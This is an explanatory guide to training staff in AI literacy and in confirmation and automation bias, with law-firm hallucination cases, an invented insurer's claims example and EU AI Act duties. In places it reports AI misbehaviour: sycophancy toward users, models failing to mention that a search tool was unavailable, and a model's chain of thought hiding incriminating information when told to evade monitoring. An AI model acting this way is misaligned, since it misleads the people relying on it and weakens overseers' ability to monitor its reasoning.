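# AI Literacy and Confirmation Bias Training for Staff Who Use or Oversee AI at Work

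## What the training is for and the terms it uses

Training in AI literacy and confirmation bias prepares employees to notice when an AI system has given them a wrong answer. AI literacy is, roughly, knowing enough about AI systems to use them sensibly. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. The two belong in one course because many companies rely on a person to catch an AI system's mistakes before they reach a customer, a court or a regulator, and that person can accept a wrong output either because they do not understand the system or because they judge the evidence poorly.

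### A law firm that had trained its lawyers

On 9 April 2026 the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency motion in a New York bankruptcy court for the liquidators of Prince Global Holdings. Nine days later Andrew Dietderich, a partner at the firm, wrote to the judge to apologise for AI "hallucinations" in the motion (Sullivan & Cromwell, *In re Prince Global Holdings Limited, et al*, 2026). "Hallucination" is the usual word for false material that an AI model presents as fact. In legal work, hallucinations include invented cases and misquoted judgments.

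The firm required lawyers to complete two training modules before they could use generative AI tools, and it tracked who had done so. The modules emphasized invented citations and included the instruction to "trust nothing and verify everything". The office manual also required lawyers to check independently every answer and citation from an AI program.

Dietderich described two failures. The people who prepared the motion did not follow the firm's AI policy, and the firm's ordinary citation review then missed the invented material, along with other errors that seem to have been at least partly human. He did not name the reviewers or say how closely they had checked. Another law firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, noticed the problem and raised it. The legal news site Above the Law, in *Sullivan & Cromwell Files Emergency 'Please Don't Sanction Us For All These AI Hallucinations' Letter* (2026),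 reported roughly 40 corrections across several documents, including wrong volume numbers and quotations that do not appear in the cases cited. Dietderich said the AI errors were only in the motion, which accounts for about half of the corrections, but he did not say which errors were AI and which were human.

The training may have been useful, since nobody outside the firm knows how many invented citations its lawyers have caught in other filings. But for this filing, nobody opened the cases and read them, even though the firm had training completion records and a sound slogan.

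In September 2025, Deloitte (2025) explained to the Australian government how false references had got into a report it wrote for the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations. Near the end of the job, the team had used generative AI to complete and format its citations. Every team member had received training that covered the importance of reviewing outputs against source materials. The team reviewed the output and corrected some errors, but missed others until a newspaper asked about four academic sources that looked wrong. Six weeks after this explanation, Deloitte's chief executive gave a harsher account, conceding that the firm had not followed appropriate review and oversight processes. Fortune (2025) reported a partial refund on the $290,000 report. The department published a corrected version, *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025), in October 2025, but it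 needed further corrections in February 2026.

The Swedish business site Dagens PS lists similar embarrassments at Accenture, KPMG, EY and PwC in *Pinsamt för hela konsultbranschen*, though Accenture blames human error and denies that AI was involved. In every case on the list, an outsider found the errors. As the site points out, errors that a firm catches in time never become news, so public scandals cannot show how good people are at checking.

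### An insurer with 1,000 recommendations a week

That requires knowing how many outputs the checkers saw and how many were wrong. In an invented example, an insurer's claims team receives 1,000 AI recommendations a week, each to pay or refuse a claim. Of these, 950 are right, meaning that a careful expert with the whole file would decide the same way, and 50 are wrong. The claims handlers do not know which ones are wrong.

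A handler who simply agrees with the system will therefore be right nineteen times out of twenty. The job is hard because agreement is nearly always rewarded and nothing marks the cases where the system is wrong.

### What AI literacy means

The European Union's AI Act requires organisations to take measures to develop their staff's AI literacy. Point 56 of the Act's *Article 3* (European Commission) defines AI literacy as the "skills, knowledge and understanding that allow providers, deployers and affected persons", in light of their rights and obligations under the Act, "to make an informed deployment of AI systems" and "to gain awareness about the opportunities and risks of AI" and the harm it can cause. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system under its own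 authority, such as an insurer that buys AI software to assess claims. The people whose claims the software assesses are affected persons.

This is adequate as law, but it gives little guidance for planning a course because it doesn't specify what an AI-literate claims handler can do that other claims handlers can't.

In *What is AI Literacy?*, Long and Magerko (2020) define the term more specifically, as a set of competencies that lets people "critically evaluate AI technologies", communicate and collaborate with AI, and use it as a tool at home and at work. They drew their list from a review of 150 documents, including university syllabuses and studies of what the public gets wrong about AI, and they argue that most people will not need to learn programming. One competency that closely fits the claims team is knowing which kinds of problem AI handles well and which are harder for it, and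 using that knowledge to decide when to call on human skill. This competency has dated less than their examples. In 2020 they wrote that humans remained better at most tasks involving creativity or the transfer of knowledge, and a course that taught this as a fixed fact would now mislead people.

AI literacy still has no agreed definition. *Artificial Intelligence Literacy and Sustainable Development* (2026) acknowledges this and proposes a narrow one. It limits literacy to the foundations, from recognising AI to applying it, and treats critical evaluation as a more advanced competency. On that view, a handler who catches one of the 50 wrong recommendations is showing expertise rather than literacy. Long and Magerko would disagree, and apparently so would the U.S. Department of Labor (2026). Its voluntary framework for AI literacy training, issued in February, includes in its definition the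 ability to "use and evaluate AI technologies responsibly", as quoted by the law firm Ogletree.

An employer need not settle the argument over what "AI literacy" means, but should know that a course can meet one definition and still not teach the skill the insurer is paying for. The broader definition suits staff training. It covers the skills, knowledge and understanding a person needs to use AI systems in an informed way and to recognise their risks, including the risk that an answer is false.

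*If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (2026), a study of how employees learn to use generative AI, finds that the existing frameworks also largely overlook the shame some people attach to using AI and the ways they hide it. An employee might draft a letter with a large language model (LLM), a model that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. A manager who does not know the letter was drafted this way has no particular reason to look for the mistakes LLMs make.

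### Confirmation bias and automation bias

A checker needs to understand their own judgement as well as the system. Psychologists have studied human judgement for several decades.

Nickerson (1998), in a review of the research titled *Confirmation Bias*, describes the bias as seeking or interpreting evidence "in ways that are partial to existing beliefs", expectations or a hypothesis in hand. He distinguishes it from deliberately building a one-sided case, as a barrister does, because people with confirmation bias don't notice they are doing it. People favour evidence for a hypothesis even when they have no reason to care whether it is true, so a claims handler with nothing to gain from refusing a claim can still have the bias.

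Part of the mechanism is a neglected comparison. Suppose a handler suspects fraud and notices that the claimant filed the claim at two in the morning. How much should that count? The answer depends on what Nickerson calls the likelihood ratio:

P(evidence, if the claim is fraudulent) / P(evidence, if the claim is honest)

If 10% of fraudulent claims and 10% of honest ones arrive at night, the ratio is 1 and the timing is not evidence of fraud or honesty. (The percentages are made up.) People tend to look only at the percentage for fraudulent claims. The handler asks whether a night-time claim fits with fraud, finds that it does, and becomes more confident without good reason.

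Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's output and to discount evidence against it. It differs from confirmation bias in that the mistaken conclusion comes from the system rather than the person.

Either confirmation bias or automation bias can lead an insurance claims handler to refuse a water damage claim that the insurer ought to pay. In a case of confirmation bias, a handler who found the claimant evasive on the telephone reads the file looking for inconsistencies and refuses the claim, with no AI involved. In a case of automation bias, a handler opens the same file with no opinion, and the AI system recommends refusal because the damage was gradual, which the policy excludes. The handler reads a plumber's report in the file that describes a burst pipe, but assumes the system must have taken it into account and refuses the claim.

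When the handler who distrusted the claimant sees the AI recommendation, it looks like independent support for the suspicion, and the handler is unlikely to give the plumber's report much weight. The biases can also combine when the handler starts out neutral. Once the handler has read the recommendation and leans towards it, they treat it as their hypothesis and search the rest of the file for support. Nickerson reports that people who have taken a position tend to make defending it their main purpose, however fair they were beforehand.

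But the two biases do not always lead to the same decision. If the system had correctly recommended paying, automation bias would have led the suspicious handler to accept the recommendation, and confirmation bias would have led the handler to reject it. A course that teaches only distrust of AI gives this handler an excuse to ignore good advice.

### Names for the mistakes

Researchers divide automation bias errors into two kinds. A commission error is following an automated recommendation that is wrong, as when the handler refuses the burst-pipe claim on the system's advice. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, a claimant submits the same repair invoice twice, the software raises no warning, and the handler pays without checking. Omission errors are probably harder to train against, because there is nothing on the screen to disagree with.

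*Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?* reports a test of whether omission errors are ordinary inattention. People faced the same events on the same tasks with and without an automated aid, and the omission errors came from having the aid. The aid also modestly improved performance on the events where it did not fail, which is a reason to keep such systems and train the people who work with them.

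Complacency means checking an automated system less than its reliability and the stakes warrant. It describes how someone works, not how a given decision turns out. A complacent handler may happen not to see a wrong recommendation all morning, and a diligent one may study a wrong recommendation for ten minutes and still accept it. Checking a £40 claim more lightly than a £40,000 one is not complacent, because less is at stake.

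The plainer terms for the outcomes are over-reliance, which is accepting AI output that is wrong, and under-reliance, which is rejecting AI output that is right. In the insurer's case, over-reliance can happen at most 50 times a week and under-reliance at most 950 times.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the older research, found that complacency arises when other tasks compete for the operator's attention, affects experts as well as novices, and does not go away with simple practice. It also concluded that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". The review predates LLMs, and training can be useful without preventing the bias entirely. An insurer, for example, would pay for a course that halved the number of wrong recommendations its handlers accepted. But whoever sells the training still has the burden of proving that it works.

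### Who does the checking

"Human oversight" is the general term for monitoring an AI system with the power to question, override or stop it. The staff who need training encounter AI output in three roles.

Some staff use AI for their own work. A handler asks an LLM to summarise a medical report or draft a letter, much as Deloitte's team asked one to tidy its footnotes. These people choose the question and often know what answer they hope for, which makes them prone to confirmation bias.

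Others approve recommendations from a system or a colleague. They may never have used the AI tool, but they are still accountable for what they approve. FindLaw describes a US case in which a judge fined three lawyers $3,000 each for signing off on an unchecked court filing that contained false AI-generated content. The lawyer who wrote it was fined $5,000. Approvers see a lot of finished, plausible work, so complacency is the obvious danger. Above the Law suggests that people who join an automated process late use "a slightly lighter red pen". This is a journalist's hunch, not a research finding, but many people who have reviewed a colleague's polished draft will recognise it.

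Staff who supervise AI agents have a less familiar job. An agent is an AI system that carries out a series of steps with little or no human involvement. For example, it might request documents from a claimant, update the file and release a payment. The supervisor has to follow these actions and decide when to step in, even though some take effect before anyone has read about them. Omission errors are a particular worry because a log of what the agent did will not list what it failed to do.

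The same employee may do all three jobs in one morning. The approvers handle the 1,000 weekly recommendations, and their results are the easiest to count.

### The two goals

The training has to help the claims team catch more of next week's 50 wrong recommendations without rejecting many more of the 950 right ones. The team could catch all 50 by rejecting everything, but it would also reject all 950 right ones, and the system would be useless to the insurer.

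For this, the team needs discrimination, the ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones. Discrimination is different from general suspicion of outputs, which is what the advice to "trust nothing" encourages. A handler who follows that advice may reject more right outputs as well as more wrong ones, and each needless rejection means repeated work, a delay for an honest claimant or, at worst, a wrong decision in place of a right one.

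The second goal allows for some extra rejections of sound recommendations because the two mistakes are not equally serious. Wrongly refusing a family's claim after a house fire is far worse than spending twenty minutes re-examining a sound recommendation. The insurer has to decide, preferably before it commissions the course, how many unnecessary re-examinations it would accept to prevent one wrongful refusal.

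## Legal duties and deciding who needs what training

Employers in the European Union have a legal duty to support their staff's AI literacy. The duty is loose, and an insurer could probably meet it with a course that does nothing about its 50 wrong AI recommendations a week. The insurer therefore has to work out who needs to learn what, based on its own AI systems.

### What Article 4 requires

Article 4 of the AI Act has applied since 2 February 2025. At first it required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff and anyone else operating AI systems on their behalf. The Act did not define "sufficient". The European Commission chose not to define it either, as Velasco, Pal and Schneider point out in *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (2026).

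An amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, replaced that wording on 27 July 2026. Employers must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", considering what their people already know, where they will use the AI system and on whom. Employers need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level of literacy. The German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, reproduces the new article in full in its *AI literacy* guidance.

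Under the old wording, a regulator could have argued that a claims handler knew too little. Now the argument would be about whether what the insurer did suited the handler and the job. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) takes this to mean that employers should document training and awareness programmes but need not certify anyone's competence.

The duty on employers nearly disappeared. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) describes the negotiations. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to drop the obligation on providers and deployers and have itself and the member states encourage AI literacy instead. The European Parliament rejected this in March 2026 and proposed a duty to "support" literacy. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, reached a provisional agreement in May and adopted the law in June. Its wording on literacy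 is very close to Parliament's proposal.

According to Recital 8 of the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), legislators softened the duty because stakeholders had told them that a strict one did not suit every kind of organisation, and because data showed that it added to the compliance burden, particularly for smaller firms. That objection is fair for a bakery that uses a chatbot to write its adverts, but Velasco and colleagues are right that the softer wording reduces employers' legal exposure without telling them what their staff should know.

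Some guidance still follows the old text. Even DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a summary of the amendment, describes a duty to support "sufficient" AI literacy, although the final article does not use that word. Employers should be wary of vendors who say the law requires every employee to reach a set level or hold a certificate.

The duty covers many people. In its questions and answers, *AI Literacy*, the European Commission says that a company whose employees use ChatGPT to write advertisements or translate text must tell them about specific risks such as hallucination. It also says that asking staff to read a system's instructions may not be enough. These answers predate the amendment, but neither point depends on the word "sufficient".

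Contractors need training too. Mondaq's *Artificial Intelligence And Human Resources In The EU* gives the example of an outside call centre that runs a company's AI tool for sorting calls. The call centre's staff need to know how to use the tool, what can go wrong and how to limit the damage, even though the company does not employ them. An insurer that sends its overflow claims to an outside firm is in a similar position.

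### How authorities enforce it

National market surveillance authorities, which supervise the AI Act in each member state, have been able to enforce Article 4 since the start of August 2026. Any penalties depend on national law and must be proportionate. The Commission says a penalty is more likely if there is proof that an incident happened because people lacked training or guidance. Someone who is harmed may also be able to sue under national law, although the Act does not create a right to compensation.

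The Bundesnetzagentur warns that a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of a company's duty of care, particularly if harm results. So although the insurer doesn't have to guarantee what any handler knows, it may have to explain after a wrongful refusal why the handler knew so little. Most employers will probably face questions about Article 4 after something has gone wrong, not during a routine inspection.

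The amended article also requires the Commission to publish practical examples of how to comply. In October 2026, *ChatGPT entra en el foco de la normativa europea sobre alfabetización*, on the Spanish site Talent24h, reported that the Commission still planned to prepare them, using its existing repository of more than 40 literacy initiatives from companies and public bodies. Employers can take ideas from the repository, but copying an entry does not create a presumption of compliance. According to the Commission's *AI talent, skills and literacy* page, the Commission checks entries for transparency and reliability but does not evaluate them. Velasco and colleagues found no published evidence that any AI literacy programme achieves what Article 4 calls for.

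### Stricter duties for high-risk systems

The Act has stricter rules for high-risk AI systems, meaning those that can seriously endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. Examples on the European Commission's *AI Act* page include software that sorts CVs and credit scoring that can deny someone a loan.

Article 14 requires providers to deliver a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Under point 4(b), as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), overseers must be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, particularly when the system makes recommendations and a person decides.

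Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", as quoted in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*. Training is only one item on that list. For example, a claims handler may be able to recognise a wrong refusal but have only ninety seconds for each claim and need a manager's permission to overrule the system. More training won't give that handler the missing support and authority.

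The 2026 amendment kept these duties but postponed them. They apply from 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026, to stand-alone high-risk systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services. For high-risk AI built into products that have their own EU safety rules, they apply from 2 August 2028.

The insurer's claims system may or may not be high-risk, depending on the details in Annex III of the Act. The Commission's examples of high-risk systems do not include claims approval, but some systems that control access to essential services are on the list. Someone with legal training should classify the system well before December 2027.

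The Act does not mention confirmation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, report that automation bias is the only psychological bias it names. To their knowledge, no earlier EU law explicitly mentions a cognitive bias. The 2026 amendment added an article on detecting bias, but that article concerns AI systems that harm or discriminate against people, not the judgement of the person checking them. A course based on the Act alone would not cover cases like the suspicious handler who rejects the system's correct advice to pay.

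Laux and Ruschemeier also find that Article 14 of the Act makes the provider responsible for helping overseers stay aware of automation bias, although the deployer controls many of its causes, including workload and training. They argue that deployers share the duty, because the "necessary" competence and training in Article 26(2) should be read together with Article 14. They call this interpretation plausible, and an insurer would be unwise to assume it is wrong.

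It is less clear what would satisfy the duty. Laux and Ruschemeier worry that providers will simply tell overseers that automation bias exists. They argue that this is not enough, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. Their argument fits the article's purpose better than its wording, because "remain aware" is a weak phrase. A handler can be aware of automation bias and still accept a wrong recommendation.

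Under-reliance is also a danger, because a provider that only has to worry about over-reliance has an incentive to design a system that encourages people to overrule it. When a handler then rejects one of the 950 sound recommendations, the insurer and the claimant bear the loss rather than the provider.

### The US, the UK and other rules

Velasco and colleagues describe the EU as the only region with a binding AI literacy duty. In the United States, an executive order promotes AI literacy through schools, teacher training and apprenticeships but does not require employers to take part. The Department of Labor's training framework is also voluntary. The UK aims to train 10 million workers by 2030 and offers free short courses, with a digital badge for those who finish, but these measures do not require employers to train their staff.

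According to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, the AI Act also applies to organisations outside the EU if the output of their AI system is used inside it. A British or American insurer can therefore come under the Act.

Data protection law may matter sooner than the high-risk rules. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. European data protection authorities say in their guidelines that a token human gesture does not exempt a decision from this rule, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. UK law has a similar test, "meaningful human involvement". If the insurer's approvers click "accept" on everything, its decisions may legally count as solely automated, even though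 the insurer believes its staff are making them.

Two voluntary documents are useful for planning. The AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) never uses the term "AI literacy", as Velasco and colleagues note, and recommends only that people receive risk training relevant to their duties. The competence clause in ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, goes further. An organisation that follows it must determine what competence people need, help them acquire it where necessary, evaluate whether that worked and keep evidence. Article 4 does not require evaluation, but an employer that wants its training to work would do better to evaluate it as the standard requires.

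### Identifying needs

The Bundesnetzagentur recommends three steps: identify needs, design measures, and keep records while evaluating and updating the training. It leaves the format and content to the employer. The Dutch data protection authority has a similar plan, whose steps SAIG (2026) lists as identify, set objectives, implement and evaluate.

For the first step, the German regulator suggests asking who works with which AI systems, for what purpose, and with what risks and opportunities. A course planner needs slightly more detail, because knowing that a system is risky does not tell anyone whom to train. For each use of AI, the planner can ask:

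- What do people use the AI system for?
- Who touches it or its output?
- What does an error cost, and who pays?
- Who could notice the error before it does harm?
- What does that person lack?

To find out who uses AI, the planner has to ask employees what they do, because a list of software licences will not show all of it. Some employees hide their use of AI, and others use features that arrived in an update to a program they already had. The planner will get better answers by promising that nobody will get into trouble for them.

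The answer to the second question should include people who never open an AI tool. At Sullivan & Cromwell, for example, it would have included the people who did the ordinary citation review as well as the lawyers who prepared the motion.

The planner can answer the last question by watching people work. They might give a few handlers old claims, with recommendations whose faults are now known, and ask them to talk through their decisions. One handler may not know that the system can misread a scanned report, while another may know this but never open the report because the queue is too long. They need different help, and a questionnaire about AI would probably not reveal the difference.

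Here is how the table might look for three roles at the invented insurer.

| AI use and role | What an error costs | Who could notice it | What that person lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clerk drafts customer letters with an LLM | A wrong date, sum or policy term; usually a complaint and a corrected letter | The clerk before sending; afterwards, only the customer | Knowledge that fluent text can be false; practice in checking facts against the file |
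| A claims approver accepts or rejects AI recommendations | A household goes without money it is owed, or the insurer pays a claim it should refuse | The approver; after a refusal, perhaps a claimant who appeals | Knowledge of which claims the system gets wrong; practice in weighing the file against the recommendation; possibly time and authority |
| A supervisor oversees AI agents that update files and release payments | A wrong payment, or one mistake repeated across many files | The supervisor, if the log shows it; later, the finance team | Knowledge of what the agents can do without permission and how to stop them; a way to find steps they skipped |

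A course on spotting false statements in text would do little to help the supervisor notice skipped steps, such as an agent releasing a payment without requesting the repair invoice.

The insurer may not be able to train everyone at once. To decide where to start, it can make a rough estimate for each role:

weekly cost of missed errors = wrong outputs × share missed × average cost of a missed error

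Suppose that each week 12 of the clerks' letters contain a mistake, costing £50 on average. The claims system makes 50 wrong recommendations, at £600 each, and the agents get 6 jobs wrong, at £2,500 each. The insurer and these costs are invented. The insurer does not yet know what share of the errors its staff miss, so it tries a low guess of 20% and a high guess of 60%.

With those guesses, missed errors cost between £120 and £360 a week for the clerks, between £6,000 and £18,000 for the approvers, and between £3,000 and £9,000 for the supervisors. The insurer can train the clerks last, even if they miss 60% of errors and the others miss only 20%. But the ranges for approvers and supervisors overlap, so the insurer would need a better estimate of the share of errors each group misses before deciding which to train first.

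The estimate of what errors cost has to include the claimant's losses as well as the insurer's. When a handler wrongly refuses a claim and the family gives up, the insurer saves money. If the estimate includes only the insurer's losses, wrongful refusals will hardly appear in it, and the course will mostly teach people to catch wrongful payments. Article 4 supports this broader estimate, since employers must consider the people on whom they use the AI system.

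### Designing the training

The second step set out by the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, is to design measures that fit the role, the person's experience and the risk, and to define goals and responsibilities. The regulator suggests building up the content in stages. Everyone first learns the basics of data and AI, some go on to learn about the organisation's own systems and their legal position, and then people receive training for their particular roles.

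Velasco and colleagues propose three tiers of training, assigned by the work people do rather than their seniority or technical background. The baseline tier covers everyone, including contractors, and teaches what AI is, which systems the organisation uses and common risks such as fabricated output. The operational tier is for people who have to use AI in their jobs, and teaches how their systems fail, how to verify outputs and when to escalate a problem. The oversight tier is for people who operate or oversee high-risk systems, and adds how to recognise malfunctions and when to intervene.

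This is a sensible starting point, and a small firm could adopt it in an afternoon. Its weakness is that the top tier depends on the legal category. If the insurer's claims system is not high-risk, the approver falls into the operational tier with the clerk, although the approver's mistakes are far more serious. The agent supervisor might end up there too, without the training in when to intervene. The insurer would do better to assign tiers by how serious an error would be and how likely somebody else is to catch it, and treat the legal category as a minimum.

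The goals should describe what people will be able to do. "Understands automation bias" is a poor goal for the approver, who can meet it by reading a definition. A better one is "can identify refusals where the evidence in the file contradicts the stated reason". The clerk's goal might be to find every wrong sum and date in a set of draft letters, and the supervisor's might be to stop an agent before it releases a payment without an invoice. Each of these goals can also be used as the basis for an exercise and for a later check on whether the course worked.

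Training cannot meet some of the needs in the table. If approvers lack the time or authority to overrule the system, the planner should report that to whoever sets the workload instead of adding another training module. This is especially important because researchers have serious doubts about how well human oversight works as a safeguard, even when the people doing it are trained.

### What records to keep

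The law does not prescribe a form for training records, and the Commission says an internal record is enough. The Bundesnetzagentur recommends recording the type of training, its content and length, and who took part. Velasco and colleagues would add a written explanation of why each role received its training. For people who oversee high-risk systems, they would also add a documented assessment of competence that the employer reviews at least once a year or when the system changes.

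For the insurer, a workable file would contain:

- the needs table, with its date and the names of the people who supplied the answers;
- the materials for each course, its length, who attended and which version of the AI system it covered;
- the results of any exercises or tests;
- the name of each person with authority to override or stop a system, and the limits of that authority;
- errors that reached a customer, and what the insurer changed as a result.

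The file should record the system's version because training can go out of date unnoticed. After an update, the claims system may handle burst pipes correctly but start to misread storm damage. Handlers who learned where the old version failed would then check the wrong claims. The insurer should review the table whenever it changes a system or gives people a new task, rather than wait for an annual refresher.

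Under Article 26(6), deployers of high-risk systems will also have to keep the automatically generated logs under their control for at least six months, and these could matter in a dispute. Laux and Ruschemeier explain that a single decision will rarely prove automation bias, and that the practical approach is for experts to review the conditions in which people worked, including the time stamps on their decisions. If an approver accepted 60 recommendations in ten minutes, the time stamps would be hard to explain, even with a record that the approver had attended training.

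Such records can therefore count for or against the employer. A file might show that the insurer knew in March that its approvers lacked time to read the evidence and had not acted by September. The file is still worth keeping, though some managers will see this risk as a reason to write less down. Without the file, the insurer would find it harder to show that it took any measures, and it would lose its best means of finding the problem before a claimant does.

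## What staff need to know about how AI systems work and fail

A claims handler can check AI output well without knowing what a neural network is. The course should include a fact about AI only if it changes how staff check output, and the trainer should be able to say how. "LLMs can hallucinate" isn't enough, because a handler can agree with it and carry on as before. The course should instead teach that an LLM can invent a case that looks exactly like a real one, so handlers need to open any case it cites.

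### How an LLM writes an answer

An LLM writes one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word. The model uses all the text so far to calculate a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. *Engineering of Hallucination in Generative AI* (2026) describes this loop and notes that, in practice, LLMs do not always pick the most probable token. The software adjusts the probabilities first, and the choice is usually partly random.

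Suppose a clerk asks an AI model for a letter refusing a claim, and the draft so far reads "Your policy does not cover damage that happens". Thousands of insurance letters continue with "gradually" or "over time", so the model will probably predict the next words well. A few lines later the draft reads "We received your claim on 14". If the clerk did not supply the date, the model cannot work out the month from patterns in language. "March" fits as well as "April", but the model still picks one without looking the date up.

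Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, put this in statistical terms. If a model cannot tell a true statement from similar false ones, its training will lead it to produce some of the false ones. They also explain why the problem persists. Most tests of AI models give a mark for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 30% chance of being right therefore gains 0.3 marks on average by guessing and none by admitting ignorance. If each wrong answer lost c marks instead, guessing would pay only when

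P(right) > c / (1 + c)

If a wrong answer lost three marks, the model would need to be more than 75% sure to gain by answering. Kalai and colleagues want the scoring of the main tests changed because developers tune their models to do well on those tests.

For the clerk, this means starting with details that follow a familiar pattern but have only one right value, such as names, dates, sums, policy numbers, quotations and citations, and comparing each one with its source. Deciding that a citation looks right doesn't verify it, because LLMs are good at producing citations that look right.

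Because chance affects the model's answers, the clerk can also do a quick check by asking the same question again in a new conversation. If the two answers give different dates, at least one is wrong. Matching answers are weaker evidence, because the model can give the same wrong date twice.

### Training on what people prefer

A model trained only to continue text would be an awkward assistant, so developers train it further. In one common method, people compare two answers to the same request and choose the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices, and developers adjust the LLM until it produces answers that the second model scores highly.

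This training makes LLMs much more useful, but it rewards whatever the raters liked. A rater who can't verify a date may choose the answer that sounds more confident. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that the training rewards confident answers whether or not they are right, and that a preference for long, confident answers encourages detailed fabrication. Length can also distort test scores. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company lowers the scores of long answers on its health tests, because a longer answer has more chances to earn marks without being more useful.

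People also tend to like answers that agree with them. Sycophancy is an AI model's tendency to agree with users or say what they seem to want. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) warn in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that sycophancy can reinforce what users already believe.

The handler who found a claimant evasive on the telephone could type "I think this one is a fraud. What do you make of the file?" That wording reveals which answer would please the handler. The handler could avoid this by asking "What does the file show about the cause and date of the damage? Give page numbers." Typing "List the signs of fraud in this file" would produce a one-sided list even from a model with no sycophancy, because the request is only for signs of fraud.

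Staff should keep their opinions out of the questions they ask an AI tool and ask it for the evidence on both sides. They can also test whether a stated opinion changes its answer. For example, a claims handler can give it the same file in two new conversations, saying in one that the claim looks fraudulent and in the other that it looks honest. If the assessment changes with the stated opinion, the handler should ignore the assessment and use only the facts that the file confirms.

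When a colleague attaches an AI summary to a claim, the approver should ask to see the question the colleague asked the AI.

### Old knowledge and misread documents

Developers train a model on text up to a certain date, so its training doesn't cover later changes. For example, a model whose training text ended in June 2026 would describe Article 4 of the AI Act as a duty to ensure "a sufficient level of AI literacy", which stopped being the law on 27 July. A newer model might make the same mistake, because most writing about Article 4 describes the old wording.

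Staff should therefore ask whether the facts in an answer could have changed, and whether the tool looked them up or answered from its training. Laws, prices, policy terms and the names of people in particular jobs all change. Staff should give the tool the current document when asking about these, or check the answer against it.

Many workplace tools try to solve this problem by searching for documents before the model answers. The software splits the insurer's files into passages and adds those that seem most relevant to the question to the model's input. This should make the model less likely to invent a date or policy term, because the correct one is now in the text it uses to answer. But the input has a limited length, so the software has to leave some passages out, and each step can go wrong.

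In the burst-pipe claim, the search might find last year's policy instead of the current one, or find the exclusion for gradual damage but miss the paragraph on the next page that covers burst pipes. The plumber's report might be a bad scan in which the word "burst" is garbled. Or the model might have the right passages and still mix up two reports by the same plumber. In most of these cases the answer comes with a working link to a real document, which makes it more convincing than an answer with an invented citation.

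The handler needs to open the link, check the document's date, read the paragraphs around the passage and decide whether they support the sentence. A statement like "The file contains no evidence of a burst pipe" needs even more care, because the tool could produce it either when the file has no such evidence or when the search missed the plumber's report. The only way to find out which is to look through the file.

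Sometimes the search does not run. OpenAI gave its models tasks that would normally need a web search while the search tool was unavailable, and counted how often the final answer did not mention this. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol left this out ten times as often as the newer GPT-6 Astra. Staff may not know which model their tool uses, so if an answer about current facts has no links, they should assume that it came from the model's training.

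### Confident wording and explanations

Colleagues often hesitate when they don't know something, and other people learn to listen for it. This habit works badly with LLMs because the same process produces their right and wrong answers. Ibrahim and colleagues note that models present fabricated content in the same fluent and often confident language as facts, and they worry that users will mistake polish for reliability.

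A confident tone can be weak evidence that an AI tool's answer is right, as Nickerson's likelihood ratio shows. In an invented example, 5% of a tool's answers are wrong, and 95% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones sound confident. A confident answer then has a 4.75% chance of being wrong, barely below the overall 5%. An answer that expresses doubt has a 9.5% chance of being wrong, about twice that of a confident one. On these figures, the handler should follow up any doubts in the answer and give almost no weight to confidence.

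The handler may also ask the system to explain itself. An LLM writes an explanation as it writes any other text, one likely token after another. The explanation may give the usual reasons for a refusal, which may not be what produced this one.

Some models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This is better evidence of how a model reached its answer than an explanation written afterwards, but it can still leave things out. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra has more control over its chain of thought than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Most of these findings come from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, so they do not show how often the model leaves out such information in ordinary office use.

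Explanations are still useful if they give the handler something to check. If the AI's explanation is "Refuse: the plumber's report, page 4, describes long-term seepage", the handler can turn to page 4 and, if it describes a burst pipe, find the error in a minute. "Refuse: the evidence as a whole is consistent with gradual deterioration" gives the handler nothing specific to check. Staff should treat an explanation as a list of claims to look up, and give no weight to an explanation that contains none.

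### Systems that score or classify

The insurer's fraud software gives each claim a score and does not write any text. It flags claims that score above a threshold, a cut-off that somebody chose.

Suppose the software scores 10,000 claims, of which 1% are fraudulent. That 1% is the base rate, or how common fraud is before anyone looks at a score. The software flags 90 of the 100 fraudulent claims (90%) and 495 of the 9,900 honest ones (5%).

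P(fraud, if flagged) = 90 / (90 + 495) ≈ 15%

Most people expect a much higher figure from software that catches 90% of frauds. A flag is good evidence, since a fraudulent claim is 18 times as likely to be flagged as an honest one. But honest claims outnumber frauds by 99 to 1, so there are only 18 frauds for every 99 honest claims among those flagged, which means about 15% of flagged claims are fraudulent.

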